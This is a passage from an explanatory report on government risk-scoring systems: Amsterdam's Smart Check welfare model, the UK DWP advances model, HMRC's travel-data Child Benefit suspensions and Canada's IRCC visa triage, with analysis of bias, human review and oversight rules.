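The developers tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. City experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which describes the journalists' own analysis, gives these results for the first model:

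| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse. The last row shows it treating Dutch applicants worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row. It reasoned that an unnecessary investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected the measure in the last row because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency.

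Equalising one row of the table would not equalise the others. The table implies that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had got the second row to exactly 14% for both groups, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 35% chance of being flagged (14 divided by 40), and a Dutch one a 26% chance (14 divided by 53). An imperfect model can't satisfy every definition of fairness when the groups differ in how many applications need investigating. That difference may not be entirely real, since staff decided which applications "needed" investigation and the city admitted that their labels were open to interpretation.

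Amsterdam measured how often its own caseworkers wrongly flagged people, which few public bodies do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The first Smart Check model was biased against men and foreigners, and was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

### How the developers reweighted the data

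The model did not use nationality, so the developers could not fix the bias by removing that variable. Instead, they changed how much each past case counted in training. A case with double weight influences the model about as much as two ordinary cases. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and less to those whose files had not, and did the reverse for non-Western applicants. This weakened any pattern that linked characteristics common among non-Western applicants with a need for investigation.

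In testing, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But the developers had not tried to correct the bias against men, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this kind of side effect. He wrote that a model that treats migrants fairly on average could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, so the bias becomes harder to detect.

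### The live pilot

In 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The trial ran from April to July according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The journalists report that the model flagged more people than the old process and was hardly any better at picking applications that deserved investigation. They do not report how many applications it flagged or how many investigations found something.

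The bias also returned, in the opposite direction:

| Selection method | More likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in testing | Men and non-Dutch nationals, especially those with a non-Western nationality |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Men, with almost no difference between Western and non-Western nationals |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women, Dutch nationals and applicants with children |

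The model probably produced the extra flags because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such files will overestimate the risk in ordinary ones. If half the training files and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of only about 9%. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

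Why the bias changed direction is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 of the women. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one in six such pilots. Chance would be a less plausible explanation if the model wrongly flagged a much larger share of applicants.

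The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse's description of its methods says that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, although the differences did not change the overall findings.

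### Why the city stopped

According to the city's project account on openresearch.amsterdam, an academic adviser who had followed the project recommended in early November 2023 that it be ended. He argued that the algorithm carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful or necessary enough to justify that risk.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

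The register's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still includes the claim that the model can judge which applications to investigate better than an employee can. The register does not explain why the city abandoned the system.

### Whether the safeguards worked

On a favourable reading, Amsterdam's safeguards succeeded. The city tested for bias before and during the pilot, published the design, and ended the pilot after fewer than 1,600 live applications. Its openness also let outsiders check its conclusions. The tax authority, by contrast, used citizenship in its model for at least two and a half years, and by its own account for about five, while giving the regulator false assurances.

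But the safeguards did not stop the project when the Participation Council objected, and earlier testing did not predict how the model would behave in the pilot. Some applicants may therefore have been investigated because of a model that was no better than the caseworkers it replaced. The city could stop the project quickly because a politician was willing to abandon several years' work, but the technical design did not guarantee that he would.

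De Zwart argues that the city used every recommended tool on "fundamentally a bad idea". He thinks past behaviour cannot legitimately determine whom the government suspects, and would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amnesty International (2026) goes further and argues that no risk profiling system can be neutral, because data about people reflect past injustices that no technical method can repair.

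The caseworkers complicate this argument because they also select people based on past experience, and their choices were biased too. Amsterdam went back to them when it stopped Smart Check. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, considers that a decision in its own right because it left a biased process in place. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why the public holds software to a higher standard than officials. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has repeatedly postponed it. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, sees no contradiction in opposing both Smart Check and the existing process, which she says the council had always considered discriminatory.

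Unless Amsterdam investigates every applicant, it needs a way to choose whom to investigate. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which treated people equally but intruded on all of them. Random selection would also treat groups equally, but it would miss more errors than a method that worked. The pilot gave the city no measurable benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination, which was reason enough to stop this model, even for someone who rejects Amnesty's broader argument. This result doesn't prove that every risk model must fail.

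### The regulator's test for human intervention

The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), has since advised on when a public body may use automated risk selection without a specific statute. The body must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. A person must also meaningfully assess each selected case. According to the Dutch government's summary, the central condition is that any consequences for the person selected must begin only after that assessment.

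The childcare benefits model would not have met a standard of meaningful human intervention, because the tax authority could withhold a payment before a caseworker opened the file. Smart Check came closer, since an enforcement officer was supposed to review each flag before an investigation began. Whether that review was meaningful would depend on how often officers rejected flags and what they checked before accepting one.

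According to a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, the advice takes full account of the SCHUFA judgment on decisive scores. A public body therefore can't rely on the advice if its staff accept the score without checking it.

In July 2025, after a public consultation, the regulator published practical guidance on meaningful human intervention, which it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). Two weeks later it asked the tax authority for a plan to bring its selection methods into compliance. The letter (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) added the condition that selection must not automatically have other significant effects, such as disqualifying someone from a payment plan because of a risk label, as had happened to parents with the fraud label.

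According to the reply from the tax authority (Belastingdienst), the regulator doubted that the authority could show its selection criteria were objective and lawful, and criticised the lack of regular checks for discrimination. The regulator was also concerned that people did not always intervene meaningfully after a selection, or that the authority could not yet prove that they did. It raised these concerns five years after its report on the childcare model.

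## Universal Credit and Child Benefit checks in the United Kingdom

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, for caseworkers to check. It doesn't tell the caseworkers that a model picked the request they are checking. Dutch caseworkers knew that a childcare file had a high risk score, though not what had raised it. In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, used a cruder method for Child Benefit. When travel records suggested that a parent had left the country, it stopped the payments before asking for proof.

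### How DWP scores requests for an advance

New Universal Credit claimants normally wait about five weeks for their first payment. Those who can't wait that long can ask for an advance of up to the full amount of that payment and repay it later. DWP used to interview applicants in person first. Fraud grew after it allowed online requests, and by the end of 2019 it had identified 97,780 suspected cases. A DWP data protection impact assessment cites a value of £98 million to £147 million for these cases, based on an assumed average advance of £1,000 or £1,500.

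The model was one of several controls that DWP introduced in response. DWP has used it since May 2022, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* by the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines government spending for Parliament.

DWP trained the model on the characteristics of past claims and the outcomes of past requests for advances. When someone asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system sends the claim data to the model, which immediately returns an estimated probability of fraud. According to Counsel, requests that score above a threshold go to DWP staff. In the *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record published in December 2025, DWP withholds the threshold, the number of requests flagged and most details of the data on the ground that this information could help fraudsters.

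A caseworker reviews the available information on each flagged request for an advance and approves or declines it, and DWP holds the money until then. In 2024–25, the median delay for flagged requests that caseworkers approved was one day, while applicants not flagged by any fraud control typically received their advance the same day. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. If DWP declines a request, the applicant can appeal or ask again, and their main Universal Credit claim continues separately.

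DWP says that the model makes no automated decisions and that a human always decides. This is true of refusals, but DWP also refers to advances that are "approved automatically", so only people whose requests go to a caseworker have the protection of a human decision.

### Random requests among the flagged ones

DWP also sends caseworkers a random selection of low-scoring requests, mixed with high-scoring ones. The caseworkers don't see the scores or know whether the model made the referral.

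This design lets DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses. If caseworkers found fraud in one of every 100 low-scoring requests, DWP could estimate how much it was paying out on fraudulent requests that nobody had checked. Hiding the score from caseworkers also makes the comparison between the two groups fairer. If they knew which requests had scored highly, automation bias might lead them to refuse more of those, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

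DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, reports that confirmed fraud was 2.9 times as common among high-scoring requests as in the random sample. This is hard to reconcile with DWP's statement that the sample combined high-scoring and low-scoring requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group, the ratio could not exceed 2, even if the low-scoring half contained no fraud. DWP may have sampled the same percentage of each group, or weighted the results afterwards, but it doesn't say which.

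The department also does not publish what share of referrals is random. If almost all referrals came from fraud controls, caseworkers could guess that any given one was suspect, even without seeing a score.

Even a well-mixed sample measures refusals rather than fraud, since a caseworker can miss a forged document or disbelieve an honest applicant. The sample also has not given DWP a reliable total. The department's permanent secretary, Peter Schofield, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that it had no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). DWP's estimate for 2024–25 ranges from £0 to £60 million.

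Hiding the score also disadvantages applicants, because a caseworker who doesn't know why a request was selected can't explain the selection to the applicant or check whether the reason for it was mistaken.

### Whom the model flags

DWP first reported that its fairness analysis raised no immediate concerns but did not publish the results, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, criticised in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity then obtained an 11-page analysis from February 2024 under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model flagged and in what happened to them afterwards.

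The 2025 assessment gives the size of the differences. In the table below, 1 means the same likelihood as the comparison group:

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag led to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
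| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 applies to very few people, because most people over 66 can't claim Universal Credit. The result for applicants aged 55 to 65 is more troubling, because the model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags on the older group were much less likely to lead to refusal. It must therefore have wrongly flagged the older group more than 2.8 times as often.

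Flagged requests from non-UK nationals were refused about as often as flagged requests from UK nationals, so DWP could reasonably say that the model's flags were equally well founded for both groups. DWP also argues that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so false requests may resemble honest ones from a particular group. But honest non-UK nationals faced more than twice as many checks as honest UK nationals.

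DWP treats a result as good when both figures are above 1 or both are below it. By that test, the model did well on couples. But if 30% of its flags on single claimants led to refusal, only about 7% of its flags on couples did. In that case, the model would have wrongly flagged couples about 10% more often than single people, even though it flagged couples less often overall. DWP doesn't publish the underlying percentages, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

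The department could not test for differences by race, sex or most other characteristics that equality law protects, because fewer than 70% of flagged claimants had given usable answers to its optional questionnaire. It also included nationality, which it said is not a protected characteristic, but section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination but promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that confidential information from DWP satisfied the IMA that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in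 the model. This does not rule out discrimination, because Amsterdam's model also left out nationality and still flagged foreigners more often. The IMA's conclusion covers citizens of the EU and a few neighbouring countries, but DWP's published figures do not separate them from other non-UK nationals.

### Whether a fair decision makes up for unfair selection

DWP calls the caseworker's decision the "ultimate safeguard". Suppose that 10,000 honest UK nationals and 10,000 honest non-UK nationals request an advance, and the model flags 100 of the first group and 227 of the second. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of the flagged people in each group, about 5 UK nationals and 11 non-UK nationals would lose their advance, and another 95 and 216 would receive it late. The non-UK nationals would suffer more than twice as much harm, even though the caseworkers treated both groups alike.

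Unequal selection can also bias the next version of the model, because DWP trains it on past outcomes. The random sample could correct this, since it shows how much fraud there is among people the model would not have selected, but DWP does not disclose whether it uses those results for training.

Having a caseworker make the decision limits the harm to each person and may also keep the model outside the UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions. A one-day delay is much less serious than the months without money that Dutch parents endured, and interviewing everyone face to face would inconvenience far more honest people. DWP's strongest argument is therefore that the harm is small enough to accept in return for the fraud the model prevents.

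The model has directly prevented little fraud. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Schofield told the committee the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that caseworkers then rejected. That is about 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. Schofield attributed a much larger reduction in fraud to the department's other improvements. DWP would not tell Trendall's sister publication whether the model had saved more than it cost.

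The Public Accounts Committee had already found that DWP had done too little to understand the effects of machine learning, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. Its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, later cited the advances model as an example of why departments must be open about such tools. DWP wrote to the committee about the model's effectiveness again in July 2026. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risk policing themselves when they withhold details from transparency records, because the public has no right to challenge the omission, as it would have under freedom of information law.

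### The trial for Targeted Case Reviews

DWP is now testing machine learning on a much larger programme, Targeted Case Reviews, which has checked existing Universal Credit claims since 2022. DWP hopes the reviews will save £13.6 billion by March 2030. It planned to have the equivalent of 5,930 full-time reviewers by March 2025, some employed by the contractor Teleperformance. In November 2026 it confirmed that it was trialling a model to help choose which claims to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the new permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said DWP would consider alternatives if the model didn't perform as expected.

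The existing reviews find errors in about a fifth of claims. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives these results:

| Financial year | Reviews completed | Claims with an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% |
| Total | 1,149,940 | 243,600 | 21% |

The errors include underpayments, so fewer than 21% of the people reviewed were overpaid. The share for 2024–25 was lower than DWP expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

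Given these figures, DWP has good reason to try a model. If better selection had raised the share of reviews that found errors from 20% to 30%, reviewers could have found the same 187,800 errors in about 626,000 reviews, and nearly 300,000 people would not have been reviewed. DWP would need to compare the model's choices with random ones and with its current method, and publish how often each wrongly flagged people from different groups. The share could be higher overall but lower for older people, as it was with advances.

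Selection for a case review also burdens the claimant more than a flag on an advance does. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that claimants have 14 days to provide evidence, often including documents that are years old, and risk losing their benefit if they don't. It also says they often don't understand why DWP chose them, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the programme, drew on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review.

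DWP again promises that its staff will make every decision. But claimants have to search for old bank statements before that decision, and a correct outcome doesn't make up for the time and worry. DWP also says that some of the model's selection criteria must stay confidential. It could tell people which part of their claim it wants to check, such as their savings or rent, without revealing how the model works. The Administrative Fairness Lab wants clearer explanations, narrower requests for evidence and no more than one review per person a year. DWP plans similar reviews of Pension Credit, which supports pensioners on low incomes.

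### From a flight record to a stopped payment

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 the benefit is worth £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but after the first claim HMRC might not contact a family again until the child turns 16. Parents who move abroad and don't report it can therefore keep receiving the benefit for years.

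To find them, HMRC turned to travel data held by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the procedure from August 2025:

1. Airlines sent the Home Office passengers' details before each flight.
2. The Home Office matched these records to a list of Child Benefit claimants and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks.
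3. HMRC removed some names, such as government employees posted overseas and people already under investigation.
4. Staff opened an enquiry on each remaining claimant, suspended the payments at once, and sent a letter asking for proof of UK residence within a month.
5. HMRC restored the payments of those who proved their case and ended the claims of those who didn't reply.

The records in the first step show who intended to fly, so if a parent falls ill and misses the outward flight, the data can show a departure with no return. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that one mother was recorded on a flight she had never checked in for, because she was in hospital with sepsis. The system also covered only air travel, so it missed the return of people who flew out and came home by ferry or train.

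When parents in Northern Ireland fly abroad from the UK, return through Dublin and drive home across the open border, the Home Office has a record of them leaving but none of their return. HMRC had not noticed this problem in its 2024 pilot. Jonathan Athow, an HMRC director general, told MPs that the pilot covered 200,000 claimants but had probably looked at only 140 cases from Northern Ireland, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026).

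### The missing employment check

The Home Office had warned HMRC that travel data could not prove where someone lived. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax records before opening an enquiry. If Aoife's employer in Belfast was still paying her every month, she had probably not moved to Spain, and HMRC would not have opened one.

HMRC dropped this step before the wider rollout. It had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they weren't available in time, so it brought in temporary workers. Managers thought the PAYE check required too much judgment for the temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. Staff made that choice at a workshop in May 2025, and HMRC had no single senior official responsible for the project. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing after the pilot, but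 its remit didn't cover how HMRC handled the matches, and HMRC didn't tell it about the change.

Two other changes made the problem worse. The Home Office search now went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. For trips to most European countries, parents received a 14-page form with 73 questions, which HMRC had not tested. HMRC's equality assessment had predicted only a small administrative burden for eligible claimants.

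HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment manually. Baum and Laux would call those staff gates. But HMRC had removed the check that would have given them a reason not to suspend a payment. In the week beginning 20 October, staff opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week, although HMRC had realised around the middle of the month that it needed to act.

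### How many parents were still entitled

The widely reported figure of 17,048 out of 23,794 is the number of parents whose payments HMRC had resumed by the end of December 2025. It is not a count of parents who were entitled. By April 2026 HMRC had almost finished its enquiries, and the National Audit Office compared the results with those of the pilot:

| Result | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
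| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed after PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

On the best current figure, therefore, HMRC wrongly suspended payments to 14,156 parents, or 59%, in the rollout. This figure combines the people HMRC confirmed as eligible with those it cleared through PAYE. Press summaries that mention "over 8,000" leave out the second group. If both counts covered the same cases, HMRC must have resumed payments to more than 2,000 people whom it later judged ineligible.

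Even 14,156 isn't exact. HMRC let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and some who had moved abroad may have kept their benefit that way. HMRC also ended the claims of people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been living in the UK but never opened the letter.

The missing PAYE check explains only some of the wrongful suspensions. When HMRC brought back a simplified version of the check, it cleared 5,327 people, but another 8,829 eligible parents would still have lost their payments under the same procedure. Some were self-employed or had no job, so payroll records could not have helped them. In the pilot, which HMRC considered a success, it had also suspended payments to 1,411 eligible parents, 39% of those whose payments it stopped. These parents lost money mainly because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries.

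### What HMRC changed

At the end of October 2025 HMRC stopped opening enquiries. It ran the simplified PAYE check on open cases, apologised, and gave parents four more weeks to respond. It had completed the cases of 76% of eligible parents by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but could not tell the auditors the average wait for payment. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. Parents had to show financial loss or distress to receive compensation, but HMRC presented the low total as a sign that few people had complained.

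When HMRC relaunched the checks in March 2026, it stopped suspending payments before parents could respond. Parents now have at least a month to respond before a suspension, and another month before HMRC decides whether to end the claim. Staff check PAYE records first. The travel data now include ferries and trains, and HMRC excludes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. The initial form is about half as long, and parents need to provide two kinds of evidence instead of four. HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week and had a separate team check all of them, then moved to 100 a week in late April.

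The NAO wanted HMRC to keep using the data. The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, less than half of what HMRC had planned for the year, but HMRC still expects long-term savings close to its original estimate of £366 million over five years. The NAO recommended that HMRC reassess the risks whenever it can't get the staff it planned for, and measure claimants' experience as well as the fraud it finds. HMRC had tracked calls during the rollout but had set no targets for how it treated eligible parents.

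DWP is considering using the same travel data for its own benefits. In October 2026 it also began requiring banks to flag claimants who may have undeclared savings or have stayed abroad too long, according to DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*. The department says a flag does not indicate wrongdoing and cannot by itself determine entitlement to a benefit. Officially, HMRC had treated travel data in the same way, but it stopped payments while it decided whether claimants were entitled to them.

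## Canada's visitor visas: software that may approve but not refuse

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses software that can find that a visitor visa applicant qualifies. The software sends everyone else to an officer, and only an officer can refuse a visa. Under HMRC's 2025 procedure, by contrast, a match in the travel data could cost a parent money before anyone had looked into the case.

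Travellers from many countries need a visitor visa, formally a temporary resident visa, to come to Canada for a holiday, a business trip or a family visit. Officers must decide whether each applicant is eligible, which depends largely on whether the person will leave Canada when the visit ends, and whether they are admissible, which covers security and criminal records. The software deals only with eligibility.

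IRCC began piloting one model on online applications from China in April 2018 and another on those from India that August. In January 2022 it updated both models and added a third for the rest of the world, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister.

### From application to visa

Suppose that Mei, an invented retired teacher in Chengdu, wants to visit her daughter in Toronto. Her application goes through four steps:

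1. The software checks it against rules that experienced officers wrote to pick out complex files. If one of these rules applies, the file goes straight to an officer for an ordinary review.
2. If none applies, a model places the file in one of three tiers. Tier 1 is routine, Tier 3 is the most complex, and Tier 2 is everything in between.
3. In Tier 1, the software approves Mei's eligibility, unless it selects her file for a quality check. In Tiers 2 and 3, an officer assesses her eligibility.
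4. An officer checks her admissibility and decides whether to grant the visa.

The officer who handles the last step can reconsider eligibility if something in the file casts doubt on it, according to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of the system's impact assessment.

The model in the second step is a decision tree, a series of either-or questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. IRCC trained it on about three years of past applications and officers' decisions. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on internal documents, reports that the software tried millions of combinations of characteristics and kept those that consistently went with approval or refusal. For Mei, the first question might be whether she has held a Canadian visa before, and the next whether she left on time. IRCC keeps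 the real questions secret, but its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, gives one example of a routine application, in which officers had approved the applicant to visit Canada in the past ten years.

*Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a law thesis that uses many internal files, reports that the model for China had five rules for Tier 1 and 159 for the other tiers. IRCC set an overall threshold of 99% for Tier 1, meaning that officers had approved about 99% of past applications that fitted the tier's rules. IRCC built Tier 3 for China around a refusal rate of 40%.

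### Why the software only approves

IRCC says it uses the system to save officers' time for difficult cases. It told the committee in 2022 that the system made eligibility assessments of simple files 87% faster.

The design also changes who suffers from a mistake. In Michigan, MiDAS wrongly determined that honest claimants had committed fraud. If IRCC's software wrongly approves Mei's eligibility, Canada bears the risk that she will overstay, though the officer may still notice the problem. If the software wrongly treats her file as complex, she waits for an officer to read it.

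Refusals also require more explanation than approvals, since few people who receive a visa ask why. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) says departments must give people a meaningful explanation and a means of recourse when a decision denies them a service.

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programs in which software can also check admissibility and issue the final approval without an officer. One grants electronic travel authorisations, which most visa-exempt air passengers need, and the other was a temporary measure for Ukrainians.

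### What officers do not see

The impact assessment states that officers will not know the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis of a file. IRCC explained why when it introduced a similar tool for young people's work permits. Data scientists from Canada's foreign ministry reviewed that tool and warned that officers might check admissibility less strictly if they knew software had already approved someone's eligibility. According to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, the department left the rules out of the officers' manual to reduce automation bias. The British Home Office's IPIC tool, by contrast, shows officers a recommendation.

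The concealment is only partial. Officers don't know which characteristic made a file complex, but as Tao points out, an officer who has to assess eligibility can work out that the file probably belongs to Tier 2 or 3. An officer who only has to check admissibility can tell that the software has already approved eligibility.

Like DWP, IRCC withholds details from the public to avoid helping fraudsters. *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*, an immigration law firm's brief to Parliament (Bellissimo, 2022), objects that nobody can look for bias in rules that neither the deciding officers nor the public can read. IRCC's own lawyers, policy staff, officers and data analysts do examine the rules before use. Their review may catch a plainly unlawful rule, but applicants still have to rely on the department's word.

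### A readable model and a sample of files

The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the system in 2018 and recommended experimenting with more complex models, including random forests and neural networks. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, and a neural network passes the data through layers of calculations. Either might predict officers' decisions more accurately, but a lawyer could no longer read a single rule and check whether the statute allows it. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

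A readable model also makes changes easier to control. IRCC's slides on the pilot describe a machine that automatically adjusted its factors using data on visitors who had broken their visa conditions. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* now states that staff oversee every update and that the system does not create or use new rules on its own.

The last safeguard is a sample of 10% of Tier 1 files, which the software diverts to officers to assess in full as if they were in Tier 2. If officers regularly refuse sampled files, the rules are approving people they shouldn't. In the work permit program, IRCC draws a random sample twice a week, partly to stop officers from relying too heavily on the software.

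### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Directive dates from 2019 and applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a federal department uses to make or support an administrative decision about a client. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it therefore applies even when an official really decides each case.

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment that it requires is an online questionnaire. Das and colleagues count 65 questions on risk in the visitor visa assessment and 41 on measures to reduce it. Only nine of the 65 require a long answer. Most of the others offer fixed choices, and the answers carry points. In IRCC's *Automated Triage and Positive Eligibility Determinations of In-Canada Work Permit Applications* (2023), for example, the answer that the project had reached its implementation phase scored zero.

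The score produces an impact level from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact), and higher levels bring stricter duties. This table combines the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide with Tao's account of the Directive:

| Impact level | Expert reviewers | Information for the public | Human decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None required | Plain-language notice | Not required |
| II | At least one | Plain-language notice | Not required |
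| III | At least one | Details of the system, its reviews and audits | Required |
| IV | At least two | Details of the system, its reviews and audits | Required |

IRCC's visitor visa system is at level II, the level for moderate and reversible effects. According to Das and colleagues, that level requires records of consultation, quarterly reviews, basic tests for bias, a way for people to override the system, and recourse for applicants. IRCC itself added the safeguard that an officer makes the final decision on every visa, which level II does not require.

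The department proposing a system also fills in the questionnaire, so it largely sets its own obligations. Tao found in 2025 that no federal department had rated any of its projects, including a face recognition app for people awaiting removal from Canada, above level II. In the visitor visa assessment, IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only approves applications. That rating is fair for Mei if the software approves her, but less fair for someone whose file goes to the slower pile, or for a person who needs a visitor visa to reach Canada and claim asylum. Tao argues that IRCC gave such people little thought in the assessment.

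The Treasury Board has revised the Directive and its questionnaire several times. In 2023 it began asking departments to assess how a system affects different groups, by factors such as gender, age, disability, ethnicity and language, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). The peer review guide followed in January 2025. It recommends reviewers from outside the department. According to the guide, the Directive requires departments to publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before a system goes into use. Tao, who took part in consultations on a fourth review of the Directive, welcomes the growing attention to human rights and disability, but objects that the public still has no formal right to comment on an assessment before the department adopts it.

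### What the 2018 peer review left out

The National Research Council focused on how IRCC had built the model. Relatively few of the past files were refusals, and a model trained on such data can score well by predicting approval for nearly everyone. IRCC therefore used under-sampling, leaving some approvals out of the training data so that refusals counted for more. The reviewers examined this method and how IRCC tested the results. They called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear", supported retraining the model every three months, and recommended monitoring each retraining.

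They mostly did not examine how officers decided the files that the software passed to them. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the official record for the system, acknowledges that the 2018 review does not cover everything in the Directive, which came into effect a year after the review. The review also could not have tested the model that IRCC introduced in 2022 for every country except China and India. That model has to work for applicants whose jobs, documents and travel histories differ far more than those of applicants from a single country.

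The public couldn't read the review when IRCC expanded the system. The department published the impact assessment in January 2022 but didn't release the review until January 2025. The reviewers' approval is good evidence that the pilot used a sound technique, but weak evidence that the worldwide system treats people fairly.

### What the quality checks can show

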